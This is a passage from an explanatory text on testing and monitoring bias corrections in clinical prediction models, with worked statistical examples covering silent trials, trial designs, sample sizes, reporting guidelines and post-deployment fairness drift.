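In a silent evaluation, software sends each patient's data to both models every hour and stores the scores where clinicians can't see them. Months later, the researchers look up which patients deteriorated and whether each model had flagged them. In the invented example with groups A and B, a silent run might show that the correction raised sensitivity in group B from 45% to 60%.

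| Per 100 deteriorating patients in group B | Corrected model flags | Corrected model misses |
|---|---|---|
| Original model flags | 42 | 3 |
| Original model misses | 18 | 37 |

The corrected model finds 18 patients whom the original missed but misses three whom the original found. Clinicians should review cases like those three before anyone uses the corrected model, because the average improvement does not show them. A similar table for patients who stayed stable would show how many false alarms the correction adds.

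Scoring the same patients with both models also makes the comparison much more precise. Suppose group B makes up a tenth of admissions, 5% of patients in each group deteriorate, and the hospital wants to measure the 15-point gain in sensitivity to within 5 points. If both models score every patient, the hospital needs about 290 deteriorating patients from group B, or 58,000 admissions, compared with about 300,000 if each model scores half the patients.

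Ideally, neither model's alerts would be live during the silent run. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, describe a study in which successful models could seem to get worse because staff had acted on their predictions and changed the outcomes. Suppose the original ward alert is live, and staff prevent a third of the deteriorations they respond to. Of every 100 patients in each group who would otherwise have deteriorated, 16 in group A and nine in group B are then never recorded as deteriorating. The original model's measured sensitivity becomes 44/84 = 52.4% in group A and 36/91 = 39.6% in group B, a gap of 12.8 points instead of the true 15.

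### What live data reveal

A model that performs well on stored data can fail on new patients, as a silent trial of a kidney model showed. The model uses ultrasound images, not health records, to predict which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) report in *The silent trial* that the model's AUROC was 0.90 on images held back from the original data. When they ran it silently on new patients from August to December 2020, the AUROC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, and the model flagged every kidney.

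The main cause of the drop in AUROC was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and saving the new images as JPEGs brought the AUROC back to about 0.85. The new patients were also younger, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, but giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51.

A model that uses health records can fail in live care because live data differ from stored data. A laboratory may start reporting a test in different units. Stored records may also list a blood result under the time a nurse took the sample, even if the result reached the ward an hour later, so a model tested on those records may use results that would not yet be available in live care. If results take longer to arrive for one group of patients, perhaps because more of them are on a ward far from the laboratory, a correction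 that closed the gap between groups on stored data may leave it open on live data.

Kwong's team retrained the model on data from the silent trial, then tested it on a second set of new patients, where it reached an AUROC of 0.91. The first set could no longer serve as an independent check because they had used it to retrain the model. A hospital that adjusts its correction during a silent run should likewise test the adjusted version on later patients.

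Some predictions take too long to check this way. *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* describes a model at Amsterdam UMC that predicts unplanned hospital admission or death within two years. It runs silently every morning on that day's cardiology outpatients, as a step towards a randomised evaluation. Researchers comparing two versions of such a model would know immediately which patients each version flagged, but would have to wait two years to find out which version was right, compared with one day for the ward alert.

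### Silent checks by patient group

In the second silent run, Kwong and colleagues compared the model's performance by sex, side of the swelling, ultrasound machine and postal code. They report a sensitivity above 90% in every group they could measure. For girls it was 100%, but girls had only six of the obstructed kidneys, so the true sensitivity could be as low as 54%. They grouped postal codes by first letter, and one letter covers all of Toronto, so this comparison is a poor test for differences by income or ethnicity.

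A study with few events can also miss a large gap between groups. *P-WIN deployment*, a study of a model that predicts critical deterioration in a paediatric intensive care unit, reports that the model was fair across demographic groups because no difference in sensitivity was statistically significant. Yet the model caught 83% of events in white patients and 57% in Black patients (P = 0.07). The plausible range for Black patients, 33% to 81%, implies that they had fewer than 20 events. A study needs about 45 events in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 26-point gap. The results justify collecting more data, but they don't support the claim that the model is fair.

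Silent runs can easily be too short to check results by group. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent run at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London that lasted six months and covered 1,052 admissions. In the ward example, that many admissions would include about five deteriorating patients from group B.

Reviews have found no agreed standard for silent trials. El Arab and colleagues searched the literature up to February 2026 for studies of clinical AI after development and found 18, only a few of which involved a silent run. They cite a 2026 review of silent trials by Tikhomirov and colleagues, which found that terminology and reporting varied widely and that there was no formal guidance. Researchers can therefore decide whether to compare patient groups and which ones to compare. McCradden, London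 and colleagues (2025) write in *Artificial intelligence in context* that local evidence is lacking on equity, as well as on performance and safety.

*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* says that ethics boards require fairness checks across subgroups at the silent stage. US federal rules on research with human subjects do not require these checks, so practice probably differs between boards. The guide also says that silent-stage studies usually qualify for a faster ethics review, which makes them easier to start than a trial.

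### The live comparison

The hospital has to show staff the alerts to find out what nurses do with the 18 extra ones and whether the added false alarms make them respond less often. The original and corrected arms should differ only in the model, with the same alert on the screen, the same staff and the same instructions for responding.

A third arm with no alert would show whether either model is better than usual care. In the ward example, both models save lives in both groups but widen the gap in deaths compared with usual care. A two-arm trial would show only that the gap was smaller with the corrected model than with the uncorrected one. A hospital that already relies on an alert may be unwilling to switch it off, so a three-arm trial is most practical before the hospital first introduces one.

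### Randomising patients, wards or start dates

The simplest method is to randomise patients on admission and keep each patient on the same model for the whole stay. Every ward then has patients in both arms, so differences between wards can't distort the comparison.

Because the same nurses respond to alerts from both models, the correction can look less effective than it is. Nurses may learn from the corrected model's alerts that patients in group B deteriorate more often than they had thought, and then watch all of group B more closely, including patients assigned to the original model. If the share of deteriorating patients they act for rises from 27% to 30% in the original arm, against 36% in the corrected arm, the difference between the arms shrinks from 9 percentage points to 6. Detecting the smaller difference takes more than twice as many patients.

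Shared staff can also make the correction look more effective than it is. In the ward example, nurses who tired of extra false alarms might act on only 45% of alerts in group B instead of 60%. If only half the patients have the corrected model, nurses get only half the extra false alarms, and their response might fall to 52.5% in both arms. They would act for 31.5% of deteriorating patients in the corrected arm (60% flagged × 52.5% acted on) and 23.6% in the original arm (45% × 52.5%). The trial would show a gain of 8 points, but once the hospital switched every patient to the corrected model, nurses would act for 27% (60% × 45%), the same as before the trial.

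Randomising whole wards avoids most of this, because each nurse usually works with one model. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* uses such a trial, of a delirium alert, to illustrate the assumptions involved. One is that wards don't interfere with each other. Doctors who cover several wards, temporary nurses and patients who change wards can all break that assumption, so it may be better to randomise whole hospitals, though few trials could recruit enough of them.

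A staggered rollout, or stepped-wedge trial, randomises when each ward switches to the corrected model.

| | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 | Months 10–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wards 1–4 | Original | Corrected | Corrected | Corrected |
| Wards 5–8 | Original | Original | Corrected | Corrected |
| Wards 9–12 | Original | Original | Original | Corrected |

Every ward ends up with the corrected model, which makes the trial easier to justify to staff and patients. But the corrected model is used mostly in the later months, when the season, staffing or treatments may have changed. The analysis therefore has to account for the month, and in this example wards with and without the corrected model can be compared at the same time only in months 4 to 9.

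Randomising patients is a reasonable way to start, because it needs the fewest patients and a single hospital can do it. But randomising wards gives a better estimate of what will happen after full adoption, especially if the silent run shows that the correction will add many false alarms.

### What to measure

Before the trial, researchers need to define exactly what effect they want to estimate. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* lists six parts of such a definition, and for the ward alert they might be:

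- Intervention: the corrected model, with the usual alert and response
- Comparator: the original model, with the same alert and response
- Outcome: death in hospital
- Population: adults admitted to general wards
- Period: from admission to discharge
- Effect measure: the change in the gap between groups, in percentage points

Write A and B for the death rates in the two groups, with 1 for the corrected model and 0 for the original. The effect is then

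change in gap = (B₁ − A₁) − (B₀ − A₀)

In the ward example, this is (18.4 − 15.2) − (19.3 − 15.2) = −0.9 points. This number is not enough on its own because very different results can produce it.

| Per 100 deteriorating patients | Deaths in A | Deaths in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.2 | 19.3 | 4.1 |
| Corrected model, if B gains | 15.2 | 18.4 | 3.2 |
| Corrected model, if A is harmed | 16.1 | 19.3 | 3.2 |
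| Corrected model, if both are harmed | 16.4 | 19.6 | 3.2 |

A correction could appear fair because it narrows the gap between two groups, even if it increases deaths in one of them. Researchers should therefore publish each group's result alongside the gap. They should also set in advance the largest increase in deaths they would tolerate in either group, and count the correction as a success only if the trial rules out a larger increase.

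Investigators also need to choose whether to measure the disparity as a difference or a ratio. Suppose deaths fell from 15.2 to 10.0 in group A and from 19.3 to 13.5 in group B. The difference would shrink from 4.1 points to 3.5, but the ratio would grow from 1.27 to 1.35, so investigators could use the same results to claim that the disparity had narrowed or widened. The specialists interviewed by Kim and colleagues didn't agree on how to assess effects on equity, so the best protection is to fix the measure before anyone sees the data.

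### How many patients the trial needs

With a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of deteriorating patients from group B that each arm needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / Δ²

where Δ is the change in the gap and V measures how much chance affects it:

V = b₀(1 − b₀) + b₁(1 − b₁) + [a₀(1 − a₀) + a₁(1 − a₁)] / 9

Here a and b are the outcome rates in groups A and B, again with 0 for the original model and 1 for the corrected one. The last part is divided by 9 because there are nine patients in group A for every one in group B. For deaths,

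V = 0.1558 + 0.1501 + 0.2578 / 9 = 0.3345

n = 7.85 × 0.3345 / 0.009² ≈ 32,400

Only one admission in 200 involves a patient from group B who deteriorates (10% × 5%), so each arm needs about 6.5 million admissions and the trial needs 13 million. The developers of eCARTv5 had records of nearly two million past stays in three health systems, so a trial this size is not feasible.

The researchers could instead measure the share of deteriorating patients for whom staff act. That share rises from 27% to 36% in group B and stays at 48% in group A.

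| | Deaths | Action by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the gap (Δ) | 0.9 points | 9 points |
| V | 0.3345 | 0.4830 |
| Deteriorating patients in group B, per arm | 32,400 | 470 |
| Total admissions, both arms | 13 million | 187,000 |

The change in the gap is ten times larger because, in this example, staff prevent one death for every ten patients they reach. The general medicine service in Toronto that uses CHARTwatch would take about 47 years to admit 187,000 patients, but the prospective study of eCARTv5 covered more patients than that. Several large hospitals could run such a trial together.

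A positive result from this trial would show only that the hospital treated patients more equally, not that the disparity in deaths had shrunk. With about 470 deteriorating patients from group B in each arm, the trial could estimate the correction's effect on deaths in that group only to within about 5 percentage points either way, which is far too imprecise to confirm a benefit of 0.9 points or rule out a modest harm. To argue that the correction reduces deaths, researchers would need other evidence that acting early saves lives in both groups.

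The calculation also assumes that nobody helps a deteriorating patient without an alert. A fair outcome measure would be something like whether a doctor examines the patient within an hour of the first danger signs, counted the same way with or without an alert. If staff notice and examine, without an alert, a fifth of the patients they would otherwise miss, the share of group B examined in time rises from 41.6% to 48.8%, a gain of 7.2 points, and the trial needs about 331,000 admissions.

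Deaths among deteriorating patients are also a risky measure because the ward alert's label counts transfer to intensive care as deterioration, and an alert can itself lead to a transfer. If the corrected model prompts transfers of patients who were never in great danger, the death rate among "deteriorating" patients falls even if no lives are saved. Counting deaths among all admitted patients avoids this problem but raises the total from 13 million admissions to almost 16 million.

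Randomising wards raises both totals further, because patients on the same ward share the same nurses and routines. The increase may be smaller than in an ordinary trial, because if a ward has a high death rate in both groups, the excess cancels out when researchers subtract one group's rate from the other's. But the gap itself also differs between wards, and that variation doesn't cancel. If the true gap in action by staff has a standard deviation of 5 points across wards, a trial with 20 wards in each arm needs about 247,000 admissions instead of 187,000. With four wards in each arm, no number of patients would be enough. The increase will be larger if groups A and B tend to be on different wards.

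A trial can be much smaller if it randomises only patients on whom the two models disagree, since the others would get the same alerts in either arm. In the silent run above, the models disagreed on 21 of every 100 deteriorating patients in group B. If they agree on every patient in group A, a trial that counts deaths would need to screen about 2.5 million admissions, while one that counts action by staff would need to screen fewer than 30,000. A single large hospital could run the second trial. Because nurses would still see alerts from both models, this design would not measure how full adoption affects how often they respond.

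Many trials of medical AI neglect such calculations. *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* reports that a review by Lam and colleagues of 39 randomised trials of AI tools found that about eight didn't report a power analysis and about seven were too small. Those trials were mostly designed to detect an average effect, which takes far fewer patients than detecting a change in a gap between groups.

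### Using a model known to be biased

A trial of a bias correction raises an ethical problem. If a hospital knows its model misses more patients in group B, it seems wrong to assign anyone in group B to that model just to see how much worse they do.

Where the original model is already in use, every patient is exposed to it, and a trial would halve that number. That is a good reason to run a trial rather than do nothing, but it doesn't justify a trial over giving everyone the corrected model immediately.

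Researchers usually accept randomisation when there is real uncertainty about which option is better. That uncertainty exists here because, even when the original model is known to be biased, nobody knows whether the corrected one is safe or better for patients. Equalising error rates in general intensive-care units widened the age gap in cardiac units, and Mount Sinai's recalibrated malnutrition score would have missed more than twice as many malnourished patients at the old threshold.

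Not every correction is uncertain enough to need a trial. Some fix a plain mistake, such as a unit error that affects one clinic's patients, and a hospital should just make them. The race multiplier in the kidney equation was a similar case, because anyone could work out which patients it delayed on the transplant list. A silent run may also settle the matter. If the corrected model catches many more patients in group B, misses none that the original model caught and adds few false alarms, it would be hard to justify withholding it. If the hospital can't switch every ward at once, a staggered rollout is then the better choice. Choosing the order of the wards at random is as fair as any other method, and it produces evidence.

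An independent committee can also reduce the risk by reviewing results for each group during the trial and stopping it if either group is doing worse. But in a trial of 187,000 admissions, there would be too few deaths to detect anything but a large harm, so the committee should also review individual cases in which a patient died without an alert. Even the silent run needs a safety rule, because a researcher may see a very high score for a patient whom nobody on the ward is worried about. The protocol should specify whether anyone will look at scores in real time and, if so, when they should warn the ward.

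Getting consent is also difficult. *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials* examined 114 AI trials with available consent documents and rated 62 as low risk, 49 as medium risk and three as high risk. Asking every patient on admission for permission to vary a background alert would be slow, and patients who distrust the hospital may refuse more often. If most of them are in group B, the trial loses the patients it most needs. US rules let an ethics board waive consent if a study poses no more than minimal risk and could not practicably be done without the waiver. A hospital could argue that the risk is minimal because both alerts leave every decision to clinicians. That argument weakens as evidence grows that the original alert misses dying patients, so the hospital should at least consult patients from group B when it plans the trial.

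### What reporting guidelines ask for

Three guidelines specify what researchers should report about a test like this. One of them, DECIDE-AI, covers small, early studies in which an AI system affects real care. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues developed it with 151 experts from 18 countries and published it as *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (2022). It has 17 AI-specific items and 10 general ones.

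Under the DECIDE-AI reporting guideline, researchers should report how much input data was missing, how often staff used the system, and how often and why they departed from its advice. They should also give results for patient groups chosen in advance and say whether they used any method meant to make the algorithm fair. Several of these items would supply information that published audits lack. However, the guideline doesn't call for breaking down missing data or staff agreement by patient group, which a test of a bias correction would need.

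Vasey and colleagues also treat a comparison group as optional, arguing that early studies are usually too small to show whether a system works and that researchers can often estimate the likely effect from other data. This is sensible for a new alert, when the aim is to learn whether staff can use it safely. But a study of a bias correction that left out the original model could show that the alert is usable but couldn't show what effect the correction had.

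CONSORT-AI, a reporting guideline for randomised trials of AI interventions, adds 14 items to CONSORT 2010, the standard checklist for trial reports (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020, *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*). Researchers must state which version of the algorithm they used, how they handled poor or missing inputs, and how the output contributed to decisions. They must also describe any analysis of the algorithm's errors, or explain why they did none. The version matters more than usual in a trial of a correction, because the two arms differ only in the version of the model.

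None of the 14 items in CONSORT-AI covers differences between patient groups, and a trial could follow the guideline in full while reporting only an average. The CONSORT-AI paper encourages researchers to explore these differences in its discussion. Under the original CONSORT checklist, trials should report any subgroup analyses and separate planned from exploratory ones. They are also recommended to give both absolute and relative effects, which would show when a gap between groups shrinks in absolute terms but grows in relative terms.

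The equity extension of CONSORT fills part of this gap. *CONSORT-Equity 2017 extension and elaboration for better reporting of health equity* (Welch and colleagues, 2017) extends 16 of the checklist's items and adds one on research ethics. Cochrane's *CONSORT-Equity* page defines health inequities as unfair differences in health that reasonable action can avoid, so not every difference between groups counts. *Engaging knowledge users in development of the CONSORT-Equity 2017 reporting guideline* reports that interviews with the guideline's likely users informed the discussion of what a trial's abstract should include, such as its questions about equity, the results of every planned equity analysis, and the populations to which the findings apply. Reporting every planned analysis would make it harder for researchers to calculate several fairness metrics and publish only the one that improved.

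These three guidelines cover what researchers report, not how well they design a study, so a trial with only five deteriorating patients from group B could satisfy all of them. Vasey's team warns against treating compliance with DECIDE-AI as a sign of quality.

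## Monitoring fairness after deployment

A trial might compare two models for a year, but the hospital may then use the better one for ten years. In that time, a laboratory can change a test or a new disease can arrive, and a correction that once equalised sensitivity between patient groups may stop working. To notice this, a hospital has to measure the model's behaviour regularly instead of auditing it once.

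### What a monitoring system does

For each patient, a monitoring system for the ward alert would store the score, any alert that staff saw, what they did about it, what happened next, and the groups the patient belongs to. At fixed intervals it would calculate a few measures for each group and compare them with limits the hospital had set in advance. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* recommends writing the plan before launch, including the baseline performance, the people responsible and the criteria for withdrawing the model. A plan for the ward alert might look like this:

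| Measure, by group | Checked | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or late blood results | Daily | Twice the usual rate | Repair the data feed |
| Share of patients flagged | Weekly | Outside the range in the silent run | Look for changed inputs |
| Alerts answered within an hour | Monthly | Gap of 10 points | Review cases with ward staff |
| Sensitivity | Quarterly | Alarm on a control chart | Recalibrate, change the threshold or withdraw |

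The daily and weekly checks don't need outcomes, so they can catch a technical fault quickly. While CHARTwatch was running silently in Toronto, for example, the hospital switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a sign of heart damage. Pou-Prom and colleagues had to rescale the new results before the model could use them.

Sensitivity takes longer to check because the hospital must wait for outcomes. The wait is a day for the ward alert but a year for the UC Davis model. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests using an earlier outcome as a warning, such as checking a model of 30-day survival against survival at five days. This works for monitoring fairness only if the early outcome represents the later one equally well in every group. Otherwise it adds label bias to the monitoring.

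Someone must also have the authority to act on an alarm. The Digital Medicine Society recommends a named steward for each model and a sequence of responses: pause, recalibrate, retire. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement describes organisations where a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional share responsibility. This arrangement brings together the necessary expertise, but the plan should still name one person who can switch the model off.

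Pausing the model as a first step makes sense if it has become dangerous, but it is a poor response to many fairness gaps. In the example with groups A and B, switching off the alert would narrow the gap in deaths, but more patients would die in both groups. Researchers still have to work out when a change in fairness justifies a pause, according to *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*.

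### When treatment hides the outcome

When staff respond to an alert and prevent a patient from deteriorating, the alert can look like a false alarm because the record shows no deterioration. If staff respond more often to alerts about one group, this effect also distorts the comparison between groups.

Suppose the corrected ward alert is live and has a true sensitivity of 60% in both groups. As before, staff act on 80% of alerts in group A and 60% in group B, and prevent a third of the deteriorations they respond to.

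| Per 2,000 patients | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would deteriorate without help, flagged | 60 | 60 |
| Would deteriorate without help, not flagged | 40 | 40 |
| Deteriorations that staff prevent | 16 | 12 |
| Recorded as flagged and deteriorated | 44 | 48 |
| Recorded as missed | 40 | 40 |
| Measured sensitivity | 44/84 = 52.4% | 48/88 = 54.5% |

The model seems to work slightly better for group B only because staff neglect more of that group's alerts. If nurses began to respond equally to both groups' alerts, measured sensitivity in group B would fall to 52.4%, and the model would look worse even though care had improved.

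In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated extra treatment after a model's alerts to measure how large this error can get. When the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value, and the share of flagged patients who went on to have the outcome was off by about 65%, although the model had not changed.

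A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. If a model wrongly predicts that patients are unlikely to benefit from intensive care, doctors may not offer it, and the patients' deaths then seem to confirm the prediction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can harm patients in this way and still rank them well after deployment. A hospital that judged alerts only by their accuracy could therefore withdraw a helpful one and keep a harmful one.

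### Recovering the hidden outcomes

The most direct remedy is to withhold alerts from randomly chosen patients and measure the model's accuracy in that group. Ansari and colleagues point out that this amounts to a permanent or recurring randomised trial. Withholding alerts raises ethical problems once staff rely on them, because patients without alerts may get worse care.

Using the invented figures, suppose the hospital needs to withhold alerts for 217 deteriorating patients in group B, a number explained below. If group B makes up a tenth of admissions, 5% of patients deteriorate and the hospital withholds a tenth of all alerts, it would need 434,000 admissions to reach that number. About 100 patients, most of them in group A, would die who would have survived if the alerts had been sent. The hospital could withhold alerts for fewer patients in group A, but then patients in group B would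 be more likely than those in group A to go without one.

Ansari and colleagues propose estimating the prevented cases instead. Their formula for sensitivity amounts to

sensitivity = 1 − missed / (recorded deteriorations + deteriorations the alert prevented)

This correctly gives 1 − 40/(84 + 16) = 60% for group A and 1 − 40/(88 + 12) = 60% for group B. In their simulations, the estimates closely tracked the true values.

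A real hospital would not know that the alert prevented 16 deteriorations in one group and 12 in the other. To estimate these numbers, it would need to know, for each group, how many more patients were treated because of the alert and how well the treatment works. If it assumed that the alert prevented 16 deteriorations in both groups, it would calculate 61.5% for group B and report a gap that doesn't exist. It would also have to assume, without being able to test it, that it had recorded every factor that affects both treatment and outcome.

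The method does not yet suit the ward alert, because it allows only one prediction per patient or stay, and the alert makes one every hour. The method also assumes that a model affects care only through its alerts, but CHARTwatch also gives charge nurses a list of every patient's risk group twice a day, and they try to assign the sickest patients to more experienced nurses.

In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) build treatment into the predictions. Their example model predicts each patient's risk of readmission with and without a follow-up appointment. The monitoring system then compares the patient's outcome with the prediction for the option the patient received. In simulations, this method detected problems faster than other methods that took treatment into account. A monitor that ignored treatment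 was the fastest when performance fell for everyone, but among the slowest in some other cases.

An alarm from this method is harder to interpret than a fall in sensitivity, and even slight miscalibration in a very small group can set it off. Without randomisation, the method also has to assume that staff choose treatments using only recorded information. A hospital whose alert gives a single risk would need to rebuild the model before using the method.

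Hospitals can measure how often patients who got no alert deteriorate, and this rate needs no modelling to correct for the effects of treatment. Ansari and colleagues show that treatment prompted by alerts doesn't affect these patients' outcomes. If the ward alert flags 200 of every 2,000 patients in each group, 40 of the other 1,800 deteriorate (2.2%). With the original model, which missed 55 of every 100 deteriorating patients in group B, the rate for that group would be about 3.1%. The rate is easy to calculate and every hospital should track it, but it also rises when a group is sicker.

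Hospitals can also track how staff respond to alerts. CHARTwatch's response pathway calls for staff to measure vital signs every four hours after an alert, and Pou-Prom and colleagues report that average weekly adherence rose from 65% in the first months to 74% by early 2022. They counted the pathway as followed if a patient had at least four measurements, which is fewer than it requires over 24 hours. They did not break adherence down by patient group, though the hospital could do so from the same records.

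Measuring response rates takes far less data than measuring sensitivity. To detect that staff act on 80% of alerts in group A and 60% in group B, a hospital needs about 51 alerts for group B. CHARTwatch sent an average of 2.6 alerts a day, so if a tenth of them were for group B, and each was for a different patient, this would take about six and a half months. However, response rates don't account for patients the model missed, and more frequent checks of vital signs don't prove that anyone was better off.

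### Too few patients to see a gap

Even with perfect outcome data, small groups make monitoring slow. Suppose the alert's sensitivity is 60% in group A and has fallen to 50% in group B, with nine patients in group A for every one in group B. With the same test as in the trial calculation, the number of deteriorating patients needed from group B is

n = 7.85 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 9) / 0.10² ≈ 217

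If group B makes up a tenth of admissions and 5% of patients deteriorate, it would take 217 / (0.10 × 0.05) = 43,400 admissions to observe 217 group B patients who deteriorate. The general medicine service in Toronto would need almost 11 years to reach that number of admissions.

A hospital with 40,000 admissions a year would see about 50 deteriorating patients from group B each quarter. It could measure the gap only to within about 15 points and would have a 27% chance of detecting the 10-point gap in any one quarter. Pooling four quarters raises that chance to 77% but hides recent changes. If the gap opened at the start of the last quarter, the average for the year would be only 2.5 points.

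Pooling across hospitals is quicker. Ten hospitals of this size would reach 43,400 admissions in about 40 days. They may not need to share patient records. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* demonstrated, in a simulation at two NHS sites, a system for X-ray and scan-reading tools that processes data locally and shares only the results. But pooling can mislead if the model favours group B at one hospital and group A at another, because the two gaps would cancel.

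Another option is partial pooling, which moves each group's estimate towards the average for all groups, and moves it further when the group has less data. The estimate is

w × group's own sensitivity + (1 − w) × average sensitivity, where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the group's measured sensitivity, and τ is the standard deviation of true sensitivity across groups. Suppose the average sensitivity is 60%, group B's measured sensitivity is 50% from 50 patients, and τ is 5 points. Then s is about 7 points, the weight w on group B's own measurement is a third, and the estimate for group B is 56.7%. If the 50% came from 500 patients, the estimate would be 51.7%.

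Partial pooling prevents a chance cluster of errors in a tiny group from causing an alarm. But if the model really does fail a small group, partial pooling also makes the failure look milder, and the purpose of monitoring is to find such failures. A hospital should therefore report the raw figure alongside the pooled one and review individual missed cases.

A monitoring report should also state the smallest gap it could have detected. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested an auditing system on synthetic patients with 16 diseases. Average error rates differed by 11 points between age groups, but the difference was not statistically significant for any disease. The smallest gap the test could reliably detect was 33 points, so this result didn't show that the model was fair. For combinations of race and insurance, the smallest group had about three patients with the disease,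 and the smallest detectable gap was 102 points, larger than any possible gap.

### Control charts and false alarms

Control charts, which factories use to spot faulty production, combine weak evidence from successive periods. A common type, the cumulative sum or CUSUM chart, adds up how far each result exceeds an allowance. For the ward alert, the hospital could use

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this quarter's gap − 5 points)

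and raise an alarm when the total passes 20. If group B's sensitivity is lower by 12, 9, 13 and 11 points in four successive quarters, the total goes from 7 to 11, 19 and 25, and the alarm sounds in the fourth quarter. None of the four gaps would have been statistically significant alone. With 50 deteriorating patients from group B each quarter, this chart would take a little over a year on average to detect a true gap of 10 points, and would give a false alarm about once in 50 years.

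That false-alarm rate is for one chart. If the hospital ran 40 independent ones, it could expect a false alarm about every 15 months.

Ordinary significance tests cause many more false alarms. If a hospital checks ten models for five groups with four metrics each quarter, it runs 200 tests. At the usual 5% level, about ten would be significant by chance even if every model were fair. Dividing the 5% threshold by 200 prevents most of them, but the hospital would then need about 560 deteriorating patients from group B, or 112,000 admissions, to have the same chance of detecting the 10-point gap. It is better to choose a few comparisons in advance, based on the harm each model could do.

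Roy and colleagues also tested a CUSUM chart in 48 simulations, with three synthetic populations for each disease. The chart tracked, in batches of 1,200 patients, the gap in error rates between patients with private insurance and those with Medicaid or no insurance.

| Alarm limit | Shifts detected | Average delay when detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 41 of 48 | 1,800 patients | 59 |
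| Medium | 40 of 48 | 3,000 patients | 27 |
| High | 38 of 48 | 3,400 patients | 11 |

The higher limit is less attractive than it looks because the errors were not spread evenly. At the medium limit, all 27 false alarms came from one synthetic population, and seven of the eight missed shifts came from another. A limit that works at one hospital may therefore fail at the next, so each hospital should set its own from local data, ideally during the silent run. The problem is unlikely to be easier with real patients, though they may behave differently from synthetic ones.

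### Fairness drift in a decade of surgery

Fairness drift is a change over time in a deployed model's fairness metrics. Gradual drift can go unnoticed for years, but sudden drift is easy to notice. In the early months of the pandemic, alerts from one sepsis model rose by 43%, and staff temporarily switched it off.

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied gradual drift using data from 1,739,666 operations at US veterans' hospitals from 2013 to 2023. They trained models on the 2013 data to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. For each quarter from 2014, they compared the models' performance for Black and White patients and for women and men. They also ran a second version of each model, which they recalibrated whenever its predictions for the whole population became less reliable. They recalibrated the death model twice,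 the readmission model six times and the pneumonia model four times.

Accuracy here means the share of patients the model classifies correctly at a fixed threshold.

| Model and gap | Without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission, accuracy by sex | Widened | Returned to near its initial size |
| Death, accuracy by sex | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia, accuracy by sex | Widened | No detectable effect of updating |
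| Pneumonia, accuracy by race | Widened | Stayed wide, though accuracy improved in both groups |
| Pneumonia, calibration by sex | Narrowed | Larger in later years than without updates |

Updating therefore helped fairness in some cases and harmed it in others. The harm in the last row is mild, since the gap had narrowed only because predictions for men got worse. Updating improved men's predictions more than women's, which widened the gap again. A hospital that judged the update by the gap alone would have rejected it, although it made the model more reliable.

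Accuracy was also a misleading guide to who was at risk. In 2013 it was 9 to 12.5 points higher for women than for men, but the readmission and pneumonia models missed a larger share of women's complications, with sensitivity 14 and 18 points lower, respectively. Updating the readmission model restored its accuracy and calibration but lowered its overall sensitivity below the original level. Recalibrating a model without reconsidering its threshold can leave more patients without help, as with Mount Sinai's malnutrition score.

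The study is strong evidence that checking fairness once before launch is not enough. It is weaker evidence about any particular gap, because Davis and colleagues tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, though they used a stricter threshold of P < 0.01. They also built the models for research, so the study can't show how drift affected anyone's care.

Even this dataset was too small for some groups. About 19,700 of the operations after 2013 were on Asian or Pacific Islander patients, or roughly 500 a quarter. At a death rate of 1%, that is about five deaths a quarter. Davis and colleagues therefore compared only Black and White patients, and no single hospital is likely to have enough data to compare more groups.

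### What health systems do now

Several large health systems have started to monitor models systematically. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework used at Stanford Health Care. It covers whether the software is running properly, whether the model is still accurate, and whether it still benefits clinicians and patients. Each model's plan specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must act and what they should do. Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that the effort and cost are a problem for health systems with few resources.

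Vanderbilt University Medical Center has built VAMOS, a dashboard for monitoring AI models. *Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system* (Salwei, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. According to Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative*, the dashboard tracks accuracy, drift, fairness and how staff respond to alerts, with preset limits, and staff can investigate, update or pause a model. The models it monitors include one for readmission.

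Vanderbilt has since made the software open source and started a collaborative whose listed members include UCSF, Oregon Health & Science University and Mass General Brigham. Peter Embi, who leads the work, said that a hospital with many Hispanic patients, for example, might spot a problem before Vanderbilt does and pass on a warning. This could ease the small-group problem, provided the hospitals use the same model and define groups in the same way. Embi called the current version "clearly at a 1.0". The article gives no example of the dashboard finding a fairness gap, or of anyone closing one it found.

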